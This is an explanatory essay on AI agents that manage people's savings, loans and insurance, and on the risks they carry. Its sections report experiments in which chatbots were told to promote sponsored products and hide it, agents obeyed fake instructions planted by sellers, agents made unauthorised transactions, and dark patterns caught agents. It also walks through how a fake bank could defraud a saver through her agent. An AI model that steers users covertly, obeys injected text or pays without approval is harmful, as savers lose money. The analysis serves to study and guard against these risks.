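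How much accuracy an agent needs depends on the cost of its mistakes. If it earns the saver an extra £260 a year but makes a serious error 5% of the time, the average error would have to cost £5,200 to cancel out the gain. Few mistakes with an insured savings account would cost that much. But an agent might also save her £50 a year on home insurance by choosing a policy with weaker cover. If that raises the chance of an unpaid £20,000 claim by just one in 400 a year, the expected loss is also £50 a year, which cancels out the saving.

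## Whose interests would the agent serve?

An agent that gets every rate and condition right can still pick a poor product for its user, because the agent's supplier may earn more from that product than from a better one. Steering means directing a user to a product because it pays the adviser or platform, rather than because it suits the user. The risk of steering depends largely on how the supplier makes money.

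### How agent suppliers can earn money

Suppliers have five main sources of income, and many will combine several.

| Source of income | The supplier earns more when | Distortion this invites |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | People sign up and stay | Exaggerating the savings, or searching less to cut computing costs |
| Commission per switch | Users switch often, to providers that pay well | Needless switches, dearer products, leaving out providers that pay nothing |
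| Advertising or paid placement | Users see or click more ads | Favouring the highest bidder |
| Selling its own products | Users buy in-house | Leaving out better rivals |
| Use of data | It learns more about users | Collecting more than the task needs, or telling lenders how much a user would tolerate |

A subscription creates the least conflict over which product to pick, since the supplier earns the same whichever account the saver chooses. But someone with a few hundred pounds in savings would lose money on an agent that cost £5 a month. People with small balances will probably use free agents, whose suppliers have to earn money in some other way.

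Many suppliers will offer both a free version with ads and a paid one without. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of this choice, points out that a more capable model can match ads to users better because it can infer more about what they want. This gives the supplier a reason to improve the free version. But a better free version also makes people less willing to pay to avoid the ads, so the supplier has a reason to limit its quality.

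Commissions can distort advice even if every provider pays the same amount. The agent's supplier then has no reason to favour one provider over another, but it still earns nothing when the user keeps her current product. If switching would gain her £5 a year and earn the supplier £80, the supplier has an incentive to recommend the switch, and to recommend another one the next year.

### A loan that pays the supplier more

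Suppose a borrower asks her agent to find a one-year loan. Loan A would cost her £600 and earn the agent's supplier a £40 commission. Loan B would cost her £660 and earn the supplier £120. If the agent recommends B, she pays £60 more and the supplier earns £80 more. If the loans ran for three years at the same yearly costs, with the commission still paid only once, she would pay £180 more and the supplier would still earn £80 more.

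A supplier that cared only about profit would recommend B when:

extra commission > chance that she finds out and leaves × future profit from keeping her

If the supplier expects to make another £200 from her over the years, recommending B is profitable unless the chance that she finds out and leaves is above 40%. Fines, refunds or a legal duty of loyalty would make recommending B less attractive to the supplier, as would any concern it has for its users.

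Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani analysed a similar trade-off in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012). The adviser in their model can find out which product suits a customer and has some reason to recommend it, but also receives commissions from providers. If customers allow for this conflict of interest, commissions can be useful because they reward the adviser for learning which product fits. But if customers naively think the advice is unbiased, providers can charge them high prices and pass some of the money to the adviser.

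In this model, requiring advisers to disclose commissions protects naive customers. Banning or capping commissions can backfire, because the adviser then has less reason to research the products. That objection seems weaker for AI agents, since an extra comparison is much cheaper with software than with a human adviser.

How much disclosure helps also depends on its wording. The borrower might see any of these statements next to Loan B:

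| Disclosure | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "We may earn commission from lenders" | There may be a conflict of interest | How large it is, and whether it affected this recommendation |
| "We earn £120 if you take this loan" | The size of the payment | That Loan A is cheaper and pays the supplier less |
| "Loan A costs you £60 less and pays us £80 less" | How the two loans compare for her and for the supplier | Whether a lender that pays no commission would be cheaper still |

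A supplier that had to make the last statement would have little reason to recommend B. The first statement would deter it much less, because it is equally true of good and bad recommendations. If an agent acts alone within set limits, its user may not see any of these statements until after the switch.

Advisers can also get round a disclosure rule that covers only some products. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent trained people to pose as customers of life insurance agents in India. They found that after the regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, agents recommended it less and turned to another type that also paid a high commission but had no disclosure rule.

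### What human advisers and comparison sites did

Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar ran a similar test of American financial advisers in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012). They trained people to pose as customers and sent them on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each visitor described one of several made-up portfolios. Some were built by chasing funds that had recently done well, some held a lot of shares in the customer's employer, and some were already a sensible mix of cheap index funds.

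The advisers tended to push actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even to visitors who held cheap, well-diversified funds and should have needed little change. They were also fairly supportive of chasing returns, which generates fees, and much more critical of holding the employer's shares, which earned the advisers nothing.

The pattern fits the advisers' financial interests, but the researchers did not vary how advisers were paid, so the study can't prove that pay caused the bad advice. Some advisers may believe that expensive funds are good investments. Later research on Canadian advisers found that many made the same mistakes with their own money.

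British car finance is closer to the loan example. Some lenders let car dealers set the interest rate on a customer's loan and paid them more commission for a higher rate. In 2019 the FCA estimated that this could add about £1,100 to the interest on a typical four-year loan of £10,000. It banned the practice from January 2021.

Comparison websites can steer users through their rankings. In 2020, an Australian court found that the hotel comparison site Trivago had misled users, because its algorithm ranked offers partly by how much booking sites paid per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was more expensive than another available offer. The same court fined iSelect, which compares electricity plans, A$8.5 million that year. The company had told users it would compare all of its partners' plans, but its contracts limited how many plans those partners could list.

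British insurance comparison sites usually rank quotes by price, which leaves less room for this kind of steering, but they have still had conflicts of interest. In a 2014 review, the FCA found that sites belonging to the same group as an insurer or broker did not always make that clear.

A comparison site's contracts can also affect people who never use it. Compare the Market's contracts barred some home insurers from offering lower prices on rival sites. In 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, fined the site's owner £17.9 million, arguing that the clauses kept premiums high. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because the regulator had not proved its case. A site that charges insurers high commissions still has good reason to stop them from offering lower prices where commissions are lower.

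### Telling an AI model to favour a sponsor

Unlike a ranked list, an AI agent can argue for a product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to browse a real Kindle catalogue and choose a book to receive. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

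One group used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last column of the table shows how accurately people could name the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
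| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference to the share of people who chose one, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled it. The warning and labels lowered that share by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could have been due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive but harder to detect. The five models had similar effects.

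Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot without labels reported any bias. If the same share of borrowers noticed that they had been steered to Loan B, and all of them left, the supplier would gain £80 in commission for each borrower it steered and lose an average of about £45 in future profit.

The experiment provides much better evidence of influence than of harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and about one point in the search group. By contrast, a loan that costs £60 more on the same terms is worse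 for almost anyone. Borrowers may be harder to persuade when they can see the price, or they may trust an agent more on a subject they find difficult.

A borrower who still reads the assistant's answers may have a simple defence against steering towards sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models acting as assistants whose operator had nudged them towards such products. A user prompt of about 20 words prevented most of the steering. On average, the most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

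That is encouraging, because a table puts Loan A's price next to Loan B's. But a table can't help if the supplier has left Loan A out of the data. A supplier that wanted to steer users could also train the model to do it, instead of relying on an instruction that users can override.

Steering can also begin before the agent compares any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study how an agent might influence a choice through the questions it asks. For example, if Loan B's lender pays out the same day, an agent could ask the borrower how soon she needs the money but not how much the cost matters to her. Loan B would then look like the better match for her stated needs.

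An agent could also promote a whole type of product. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends buying a good treadmill because the dominant manufacturer has paid for the suggestion. The answer names no brand, so there is nothing to label as sponsored. In finance, a fund company could pay an agent to tell savers with £10,000 in cash to invest it. That advice is good for some savers and bad for others, so the influence would be very hard to prove.

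### Who pays the main assistants today?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not on Plus or Pro. Free users can turn them off in return for lower usage limits.

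According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, appear below the response with a clear label, and don't influence what ChatGPT recommends. Advertisers can't see users' conversations. If this works as described, a lender can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend Loan B. The arrangement is also closer to the mild conditions in the eBook experiment than to the persuading chatbot. However, outsiders can't easily check that ads are kept apart from answers, because they would need the system's instructions and logs.

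Advertisers bid for space in an auction that also takes relevance into account. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also ask the system to favour people who are likely to complete an action, such as a purchase.

Ads for financial products are still limited. In April, OpenAI dropped a default block on ads in conversations about financial advice, though it told Marketing Brew that it wasn't widely including them there (*ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*). OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved US advertisers to promote deposit accounts, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and insurance, case by case. They bar ads for debt settlement, and any ads in conversations about serious financial hardship. Financial ads outside the US need OpenAI's specific approval, so a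 British saver is unlikely to see many.

The free and Go plans also include ChatGPT's finance features. With personalisation on, the system can choose an ad using the current chat, including ChatGPT's own personalised replies. If a user asks whether her savings rate is too low, the answer could affect which ad she sees below it. She can turn personalisation off, but ads can still reflect the topic of the current chat.

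OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Users should at least know whose agent it is, but in the eBook experiment that kind of knowledge had little effect on participants' choices.

The other is the planned link with Intuit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* reports that it would let users book a session with a tax expert and apply for a credit card. Intuit owns Credit Karma, a comparison service that earns money when its users take out cards and loans. If ChatGPT's card recommendations led to similar payments, the conflict of interest would be much closer to the one over Loan B than any created by ChatGPT's current ads.

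Anthropic has said it will keep ads out of conversations with Claude, and ran Super Bowl commercials about it, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. Its finance product is open only to paying subscribers, so its income doesn't depend on which financial account they choose. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to select ads for its AI Overviews, and that Microsoft uses signals from the conversation. Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, began using people's chats with its Meta AI assistant to personalise ads in many countries in December 2025.

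Any of these policies could change. Salvi and colleagues recall that ads in chatbots were once described within the industry as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

### When the agent belongs to the bank

A bank's own agent has a conflict of interest, but it can still help customers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) describes Smart Cash, a JPMorgan tool that aims to move clients' money automatically between current accounts and higher-yielding products at its brokerage. The money would earn more but stay with JPMorgan.

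Suppose a customer has $10,000 earning 0.1%, and Smart Cash moves it to a product that pays 3.3%. She gains $320 a year. If another firm offers 4% on similar terms, an independent agent could earn her another $70. Smart Cash would still deliver more than four-fifths of the possible gain, without her having to open an account elsewhere. That is a good deal for someone who would otherwise do nothing, though she should check whether deposit insurance covers the new product.

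A bank gives up some cheap funding when its own agent moves a customer's money to an account that pays more. Customers of JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, so these banks have a strong reason to leave most customers where they are. But if outside agents might move customers to other banks, a bank has a reason to offer its own agent, because it would rather earn less on a customer than lose her. Without that threat, the bank would have less reason to keep its rates attractive.

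This makes the October 2026 blocks look less neutral. The banks may be right about security, but with the blocks in place, JPMorgan's own tool could move a customer's cash automatically while a rival's could only tell her to move it herself.

Mills thinks a British bank's agent could eventually show products from the whole market, but could also limit switching if the bank designs it mainly to keep customers.

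### Would the agent's owner replace the bank as gatekeeper?

Independent agents may weaken banks' power over passive customers and then gain similar power themselves. Mills argues that control of the agent could become a major source of market power. Banks now compete for attention through branches, brands and advertising. If an agent turns a saver's request into a shortlist, much of that competition is over before she sees any bank's name. The agent's owner decides which banks to include, how to rank them and what happens by default. Banks would then compete to please the owner through paid placement, exclusive partnerships or certification schemes.

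Suppose a bank can afford to spend £400 a year on a £10,000 deposit. It could pay the saver 4%. But if most savers come through one agent, and its owner charges the bank £80 a year for each saver, the bank could pay only 3.2%. The saver still does better than in an account paying 1%, but the agent's owner takes £80 a year that the saver might otherwise have received through competition.

How much power the owner gets depends partly on how agents connect to providers. Mills describes three ways to connect them. An AI company can make direct deals with individual banks, which tends to favour big banks with more to offer. It can connect through a private gateway, such as a comparison site, which covers more providers but sets its own fees and rankings. Or it can use open standards that let any qualifying agent or provider join on similar terms. Open standards leave the least room for a gatekeeper,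 but they may develop slowly, and companies that hope to control the customer relationship have little reason to speed them up.

Middlemen are already common in British finance. Mills notes that insurers sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly, and that around 90% of first-time buyers get their mortgage through a broker. He expects agents to shift this role to new companies more than to remove it. The new middlemen could be more powerful than the old ones, because a comparison site shows a list that users can inspect, whereas an agent may give a single answer or make the switch itself.

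This is a forecast about 2030, however. Today only 16% of UK adults ask general AI tools financial questions, and several large companies are competing to answer them. Big banks also have some power of their own. *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete* (Crosman, 2026) reports on a study in which JPMorgan had nearly a third of the "mindshare" in five AI tools' answers to consumer-banking questions. An agent that left out such a familiar bank might lose its users' trust, so its owner would have less power over JPMorgan than over a small building society.

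### Can users simply change agents?

Defenders of agents can reply that a supplier that cheats its users will lose them to a better one. Moving access to account data is fairly easy, since a user can disconnect ChatGPT from her bank and connect another assistant, usually within minutes.

What the agent has learned about her is harder to move. OpenAI lets users view and delete the financial details that ChatGPT remembers, so she could copy them to a new agent by hand, but that agent would still lack the context of her old conversations. She therefore gives up more by leaving an agent that has become more useful through long use.

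Defaults may matter more. Most people who get a phone with a built-in assistant won't compare that assistant with others, and companies will pay a lot to have theirs built in. Evidence in an American antitrust case showed that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, although users could change it in a few taps.

The biggest problem is that a borrower who took Loan B has no apparent reason to complain. Her payments are what the agent said they would be, and she never sees Loan A. She can judge the agent only by comparing its choice with another loan, so an agent that chooses badly may still keep her as a customer.

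A consumer can get a second opinion cheaply by asking another assistant. If this takes her 15 minutes and she values her time at £15 an hour, the check costs her £3.75, so it is worth making if it has more than about a 6% chance of saving her £60. Most people in the FCA's survey who used AI to shop for savings already checked its advice elsewhere.

A second agent's opinion helps less if the same lenders pay both agents' suppliers, since both agents may then leave out the same cheap loan. It is also of little use if the user never looks at the first agent's recommendation. Someone who has left £10,000 in savings at 1% interest for years may be glad to let an agent act alone, but she is unlikely to check every year whether another agent would have done better.

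## Can sellers or criminals manipulate the agent?

An agent can serve its user badly even if its supplier is honest, because it acts on web pages that other people wrote. A bank may describe its account in whatever way makes agents most likely to choose it, which is lawful as long as the description is true. A website may use deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box that adds legal cover to a car insurance policy, so that the agent buys something its user never asked for. A few pages come from fraudsters, who have no real product and want the user's money or passwords.

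### Persuasion written for agents

Sellers already tailor descriptions, badges and reviews to human buyers. They have good reason to do the same for agents, because labels strongly affected the agents in Allouah's mock shop. Some of this tailoring could help savers. For example, a bank might publish its withdrawal terms in a form that software can read so that agents will choose it.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a market in which the sellers have agents too. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent for each. A customer's agent might have to find a Mexican restaurant that served certain dishes and had outdoor seating. It searched a list, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

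benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. Value was twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $20 on average and the agent paid $18, the customer gained $22 if the restaurant had outdoor seating and lost $18 if it didn't.

The better models beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they could ask questions and find out about the seating. This is encouraging for loans and insurance, where much of what a customer needs to know isn't on a public page. But the models made worse choices from longer lists. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

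The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. If agents chose savings accounts this way, a bank would gain more by answering quickly than by paying more interest. A saver with £10,000 would lose £50 a year if her agent took an immediate offer of 3.5% and ignored a slower one of 4%. An agent's supplier could probably prevent this with ordinary code that collects all the offers before the model sees any.

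In another experiment, some businesses put invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors or fake instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the business that planted them. Invented awards and reviews also won extra sales from the small models. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, but the gap between them may persist. If free agents run on smaller models to save money, the people with the least savings could get the agents that are easiest to fool.

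### Traps on the page

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested how often deceptive web design, which researchers call "dark patterns", works on agents. It used 600 tasks on websites generated for the study and 100 on saved copies of real ones. In a typical task, an agent had to buy flowers on a page with premium shipping already selected. In every task, the agent could avoid the dark pattern and still finish.

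The traps caught the six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites, compared with 31% for people. On the same pages without traps, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the unwanted result, so the traps caused the failures. The table gives the range across the six agents for each kind of trap, with financial examples added.

| Kind of trap | Financial example | Agents caught | People caught |
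|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | An insurer makes its cancellation page hard to find | 86–100% | 44% |
| Social proof | A page says thousands of people opened this account today | 60–94% | 18% |
| Urgency | A countdown runs beside a loan offer | 50–88% | 23% |
| Sneaking | A form adds extra cover unless the buyer unticks a box | 50–86% | 55% |
| Forced action | A form makes marketing consent look compulsory | 46–72% | 34% |
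| Misdirection | A bright button leads to the dearer policy | 47–66% | 23% |

Obstruction is especially relevant to switching, because a provider about to lose a customer has a reason to make leaving difficult. It was also the most effective kind of trap against every agent but one.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to AI agents, because the researchers had an agent attempt each task while they were building the generated sites and used the results to make the traps harder. This favored traps that work on AI. But the gap was also large on the copies of real websites, where the traps caught agents 55% to 71% of the time and people 33% of the time.

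Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more likely to fall for the traps. Stronger models were harder to manipulate in the marketplace experiment, but that experiment tested a different skill: whether they would doubt claims such as a restaurant's invented award, rather than whether they would notice a ticked box. An agent that is very good at completing forms may also complete the parts it should leave alone. Warnings in the agent's instructions and separate models that watched for manipulation helped only some of the time.

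These rates are out of date because the tests used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models that their makers have since replaced. Similar tests by other researchers include *SusBench* (2025), which adds traps to 55 live websites, and *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), which uses pairs of tasks that are identical except that one contains a misleading chart. In a chart comparing investment funds, a cut-off axis can make a small difference in returns look large.

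*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) counts giving up on a task as successfully avoiding a trap. That is sensible if the agent was about to buy unwanted insurance. But if a bank obstructs a switch until the agent gives up, that also counts as success, even though the saver stays at 1%, as the bank intended.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. It can work because a language model receives its user's request and the page as one stream of text. Developers train the model to obey the request and treat the page only as information, but the model can still confuse the two. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* explains that browser agents are particularly exposed because any web page, document or advert they load could carry an attack.

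The possible damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it only reads public pages, an attacker may get it to give a bad answer. If it also has the user's bank data, it may leak that data. If it can make payments, it may send money to the attacker. An agent that carries out a whole switch needs all of these abilities. ChatGPT's finance features can't move money, so an injected instruction couldn't make them send the saver's £10,000 anywhere. Muse can browse, read account data and pay at checkouts, so the separate program that checks what it sends out is especially important.

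AI companies' defences have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on a model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time when attackers had ten attempts and 63% when they had 100. The table shows more recent results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

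| Model | At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (older) | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 2.0% |

The comparison between companies is rough because they may have used different settings and safeguards. Both have since released newer models, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes further improvement in resistance to these attacks.

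Repeated attempts matter because a fraudster can practise on his own copy of an agent before he targets anyone else's, and he needs to find only one weakness that works on many users. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. The model therefore seems to have resisted attack in some situations however often the attackers tried, while in others repeated attempts could expose a weakness.

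The software around the model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The success rate later fell to zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. But someone who runs a model through an open-source agent may not get the same protection as in the company's own product.

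It is too early to call the problem solved. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks worked on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its tasks are closer to managing someone's finances than those in many other tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

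Agents can also make unwanted payments without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks designed to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. With instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The rates should be lower in ordinary use, where tasks aren't designed to cause mistakes. Still, telling an agent to ask first is weaker protection than having the bank hold the money until the customer approves.

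### How a fake bank could take the money

A fraudster may be able to manipulate an agent without prompt injection. Suppose he builds a website for a savings bank that doesn't exist and advertises 4.6% with instant access, while honest banks are paying 4%. The site claims to have deposit insurance and sets out its terms so that agents can easily find and read them. The fraudster can offer any rate because he will never pay it, so an agent that ranks accounts only by rate will put his first.

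The saver asks for the best instant-access account. Her agent finds the fake bank and fills in the application with her name, address and date of birth, which are useful to a thief even if she sends no money. It then shows her the rate, gets her approval and sends £10,000 to the account number on the website. The fraudster quickly moves the money on. The website shows a balance that grows every month, so when the agent checks the account, it reports no problems. She discovers the fraud only when she tries to withdraw money.

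Several existing British checks could interrupt this, but most of them assume that a person is paying attention.

| Check | How it could stop the fraud | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| FCA register of authorised firms | The agent finds no such bank and doesn't apply | The fake bank has copied a real firm's name and number |
| Payee-name check | The saver's bank warns that the account is in another name | The name matches, or the agent ignores the warning |
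| Scam warnings and questions | The saver realises that something is wrong | The agent clicks through them for her |
| Holding period | The bank delays the payment and investigates | The bank suspects nothing, or the saver vouches for the payment |

The register is the safeguard best suited to agents, because few savers look up a bank before applying, but software can do it every time. The agent should also compare the website and phone number with those on the register, because fraudsters often impersonate real firms. It has to make these checks before filling in the application, or a fraudster will already have the saver's personal details.

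Payee-name checks depend more on how the agent gets into the account. The bank compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns her if they differ. She can see the warning if she approves the payment in her own banking app, but if the agent has logged in as her, the warning appears in the agent's browser and she will see it only if the agent passes it on. The same applies to questions the bank asks, such as whether anyone has pressed her to move her savings.

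A holding period works whether the customer or her agent makes the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank would normally use that time to contact the customer. But she may truthfully say that she asked her agent to find a better account, and she may trust its choice more than the bank's warning. If the payment goes through, her right to a refund depends on rules that Parliament and regulators wrote for people who make their own payments.

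The fraud could also spread faster than an ordinary scam, because a website that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others, while a criminal who deceives people usually has to persuade each victim. But once one victim reports the fake bank, the agent's supplier can block it for all its users at once. The total loss would depend heavily on how long that first report takes, and the fake bank could delay it for a long time by showing victims convincing monthly interest.

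### Could the agent manipulate its user?

According to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is also concerned that the agent's own personalised support could turn into manipulation and leave people with less control over their choices.

An agent with access to a user's full financial data could use it to manipulate her. It could tell that she runs short of money in the last week of most months, that she recently paid a vet's bill and that she has accepted every credit offer she received on a Friday evening. A lender could pay the agent's supplier to suggest a loan on a Friday evening late in the month, when she is likely to be short of money. A regulator would find the practice hard to detect, because the suggestion might contain no false statement and another user with the same balance might never see it.

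Good evidence shows that AI can persuade people. KPMG's *Agentic AI in retail* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that AI-generated content influenced beliefs in experiments at least as effectively as non-experts did. The eBook experiment also found a large effect on product choices.

The evidence that personal data makes this much worse is weaker. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to each person added much less persuasive effect than training or prompting the models to be persuasive. But political opinions are a poor guide to borrowing, where knowing the day someone runs out of money could help a lender a great deal. None of these experiments gave an AI system people's bank records and measured what those people then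 bought.

An agent could also treat users differently without anyone intending to manipulate them, as happened with the models that recommended more expensive health insurance to wealthier users. If the agent's supplier earned commission, it would have little reason to correct such a pattern.

### Could agents protect people instead?

Supporters reply that an agent can't be embarrassed into buying, doesn't get tired reading a long policy and can check every provider against a register. The CMA accepts, in a summary reproduced in *UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warn AI agents may not be*, that agents could help people who find markets hard to deal with, including vulnerable consumers. Mills also expects AI to strengthen both attacks and defences, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

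In tests so far, agents have resisted some manipulative sales tactics but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored false warnings about competitors in a simulated market. But every agent that Cuvin and colleagues tested fell for countdowns and other urgency tactics at least twice as often as people did. Agents did better relative to people on hidden extras, a rough test of reading the small print, though even the best agent missed them 50% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

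Neither experiment tested whether an agent can spot a fake bank. A useful trial would show agents and people the same mix of real and fake savings sites, including some that impersonate authorised firms, and count how many fakes each group accepted and how many real banks it rejected.

Agents may have an advantage here, because they can reject a savings account over a small doubt with little loss to the saver. If an agent wrongly rejects a real bank and picks another that pays 0.1 percentage points less, a saver with £10,000 loses £10 a year. If it accepts a fake one, she could lose all of it. On those figures, over one year, the agent should reject any bank with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fake. A person who has spent an afternoon finding the best rate may be reluctant to start again over such a small doubt, but an agent can move to the next bank on the list in seconds.

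## If many people used agents, would prices improve, and for whom?

When one saver's agent moves her £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4%, no bank changes its rates. If millions of agents did the same, banks would lose a lot of cheap deposits and would have to decide whether to pay more. Their decision could raise rates for people who never use an agent, or leave those people at 1%.

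### When would a bank pay everyone more?

Imagine a bank with 1,000 savers who each hold £10,000. The bank earns 4.5% on the money, and its rivals pay 4%. If it also pays 4%, it keeps all its savers and makes £50 a year on each. If it pays 1%, the active savers leave, but it makes £350 on each inactive saver who stays. The low rate is more profitable when:

3.5% × share of savers who are inactive > 0.5%

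If we ignore new business, the bank will pay 1% until six in seven savers are active.

| Active savers | Yearly profit if the bank pays 4% | Yearly profit if it pays 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | £50,000 | £245,000 |
| 60% | £50,000 | £140,000 |
| 80% | £50,000 | £70,000 |
| 90% | £50,000 | £35,000 |

In this model, inactive savers gain nothing for a long time as agents spread, then gain £300 a year each once the bank raises the rate it pays them. Real banks have different customers and costs, so they would raise their rates at different times.

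A higher rate can also attract new savers, which changes the calculation, especially for small banks. With 30% of its savers active, the bank in the example gives up £195,000 a year by paying 4%, so it would need 3,900 new savers to make up for it. A new bank has no profit from inactive savers to lose and can pay 4% from the start. The model also assumes that the bank still earns 4.5% on deposits that savers could withdraw at any moment, which may be optimistic.

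Agents that ignore small gains would lead the bank to raise its rate sooner. If every agent moved money only for a gain of at least £50 a year, the bank could keep everyone by paying slightly more than 3.5%. It would make almost £100 on each saver, which is more profitable than paying 1% once about five in seven savers are active. Inactive savers would get a smaller rise, but they would get it earlier.

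The example so far assumes that the bank pays everyone the same rate, but it could pay 4% on a new account and leave existing customers in an old one at 1%, as many British banks do. Its active savers would leave the old account, and other banks' active savers would come to the new one. If arrivals matched departures and 90% of savers were active, the bank would make £80,000, compared with £50,000 from paying everyone 4%. Paying two rates would be more profitable as long as some savers were inactive, so a saver who did nothing would stay at 1% however many other people used agents.

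### When do active shoppers help everyone else?

Economists studied this question long before AI agents existed. In *A Model of Sales*, Varian (1980) divided shoppers into informed and uninformed groups and showed why shops might vary their prices at random. A shop that always charged a high price would lose every informed shopper to a slightly cheaper rival, while one that always charged a low price would give up profit on the uninformed shoppers.

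Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, sets out a version in which some buyers find the cheapest seller and the rest choose one at random. In words, each seller sets its prices so that:

(share who compare × chance that every rival charges more + share who don't compare ÷ number of sellers) × margin = (share who don't compare ÷ number of sellers) × highest possible margin

The left side is the seller's expected profit at any price it sometimes charges. The right side is its profit from charging the highest price and selling only to people who don't compare. The two must be equal, because a seller would stop charging any price that earned it less.

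The table applies this formula to two insurers selling the same policy. It assumes that buyers would pay up to £100 more than the policy costs to provide.

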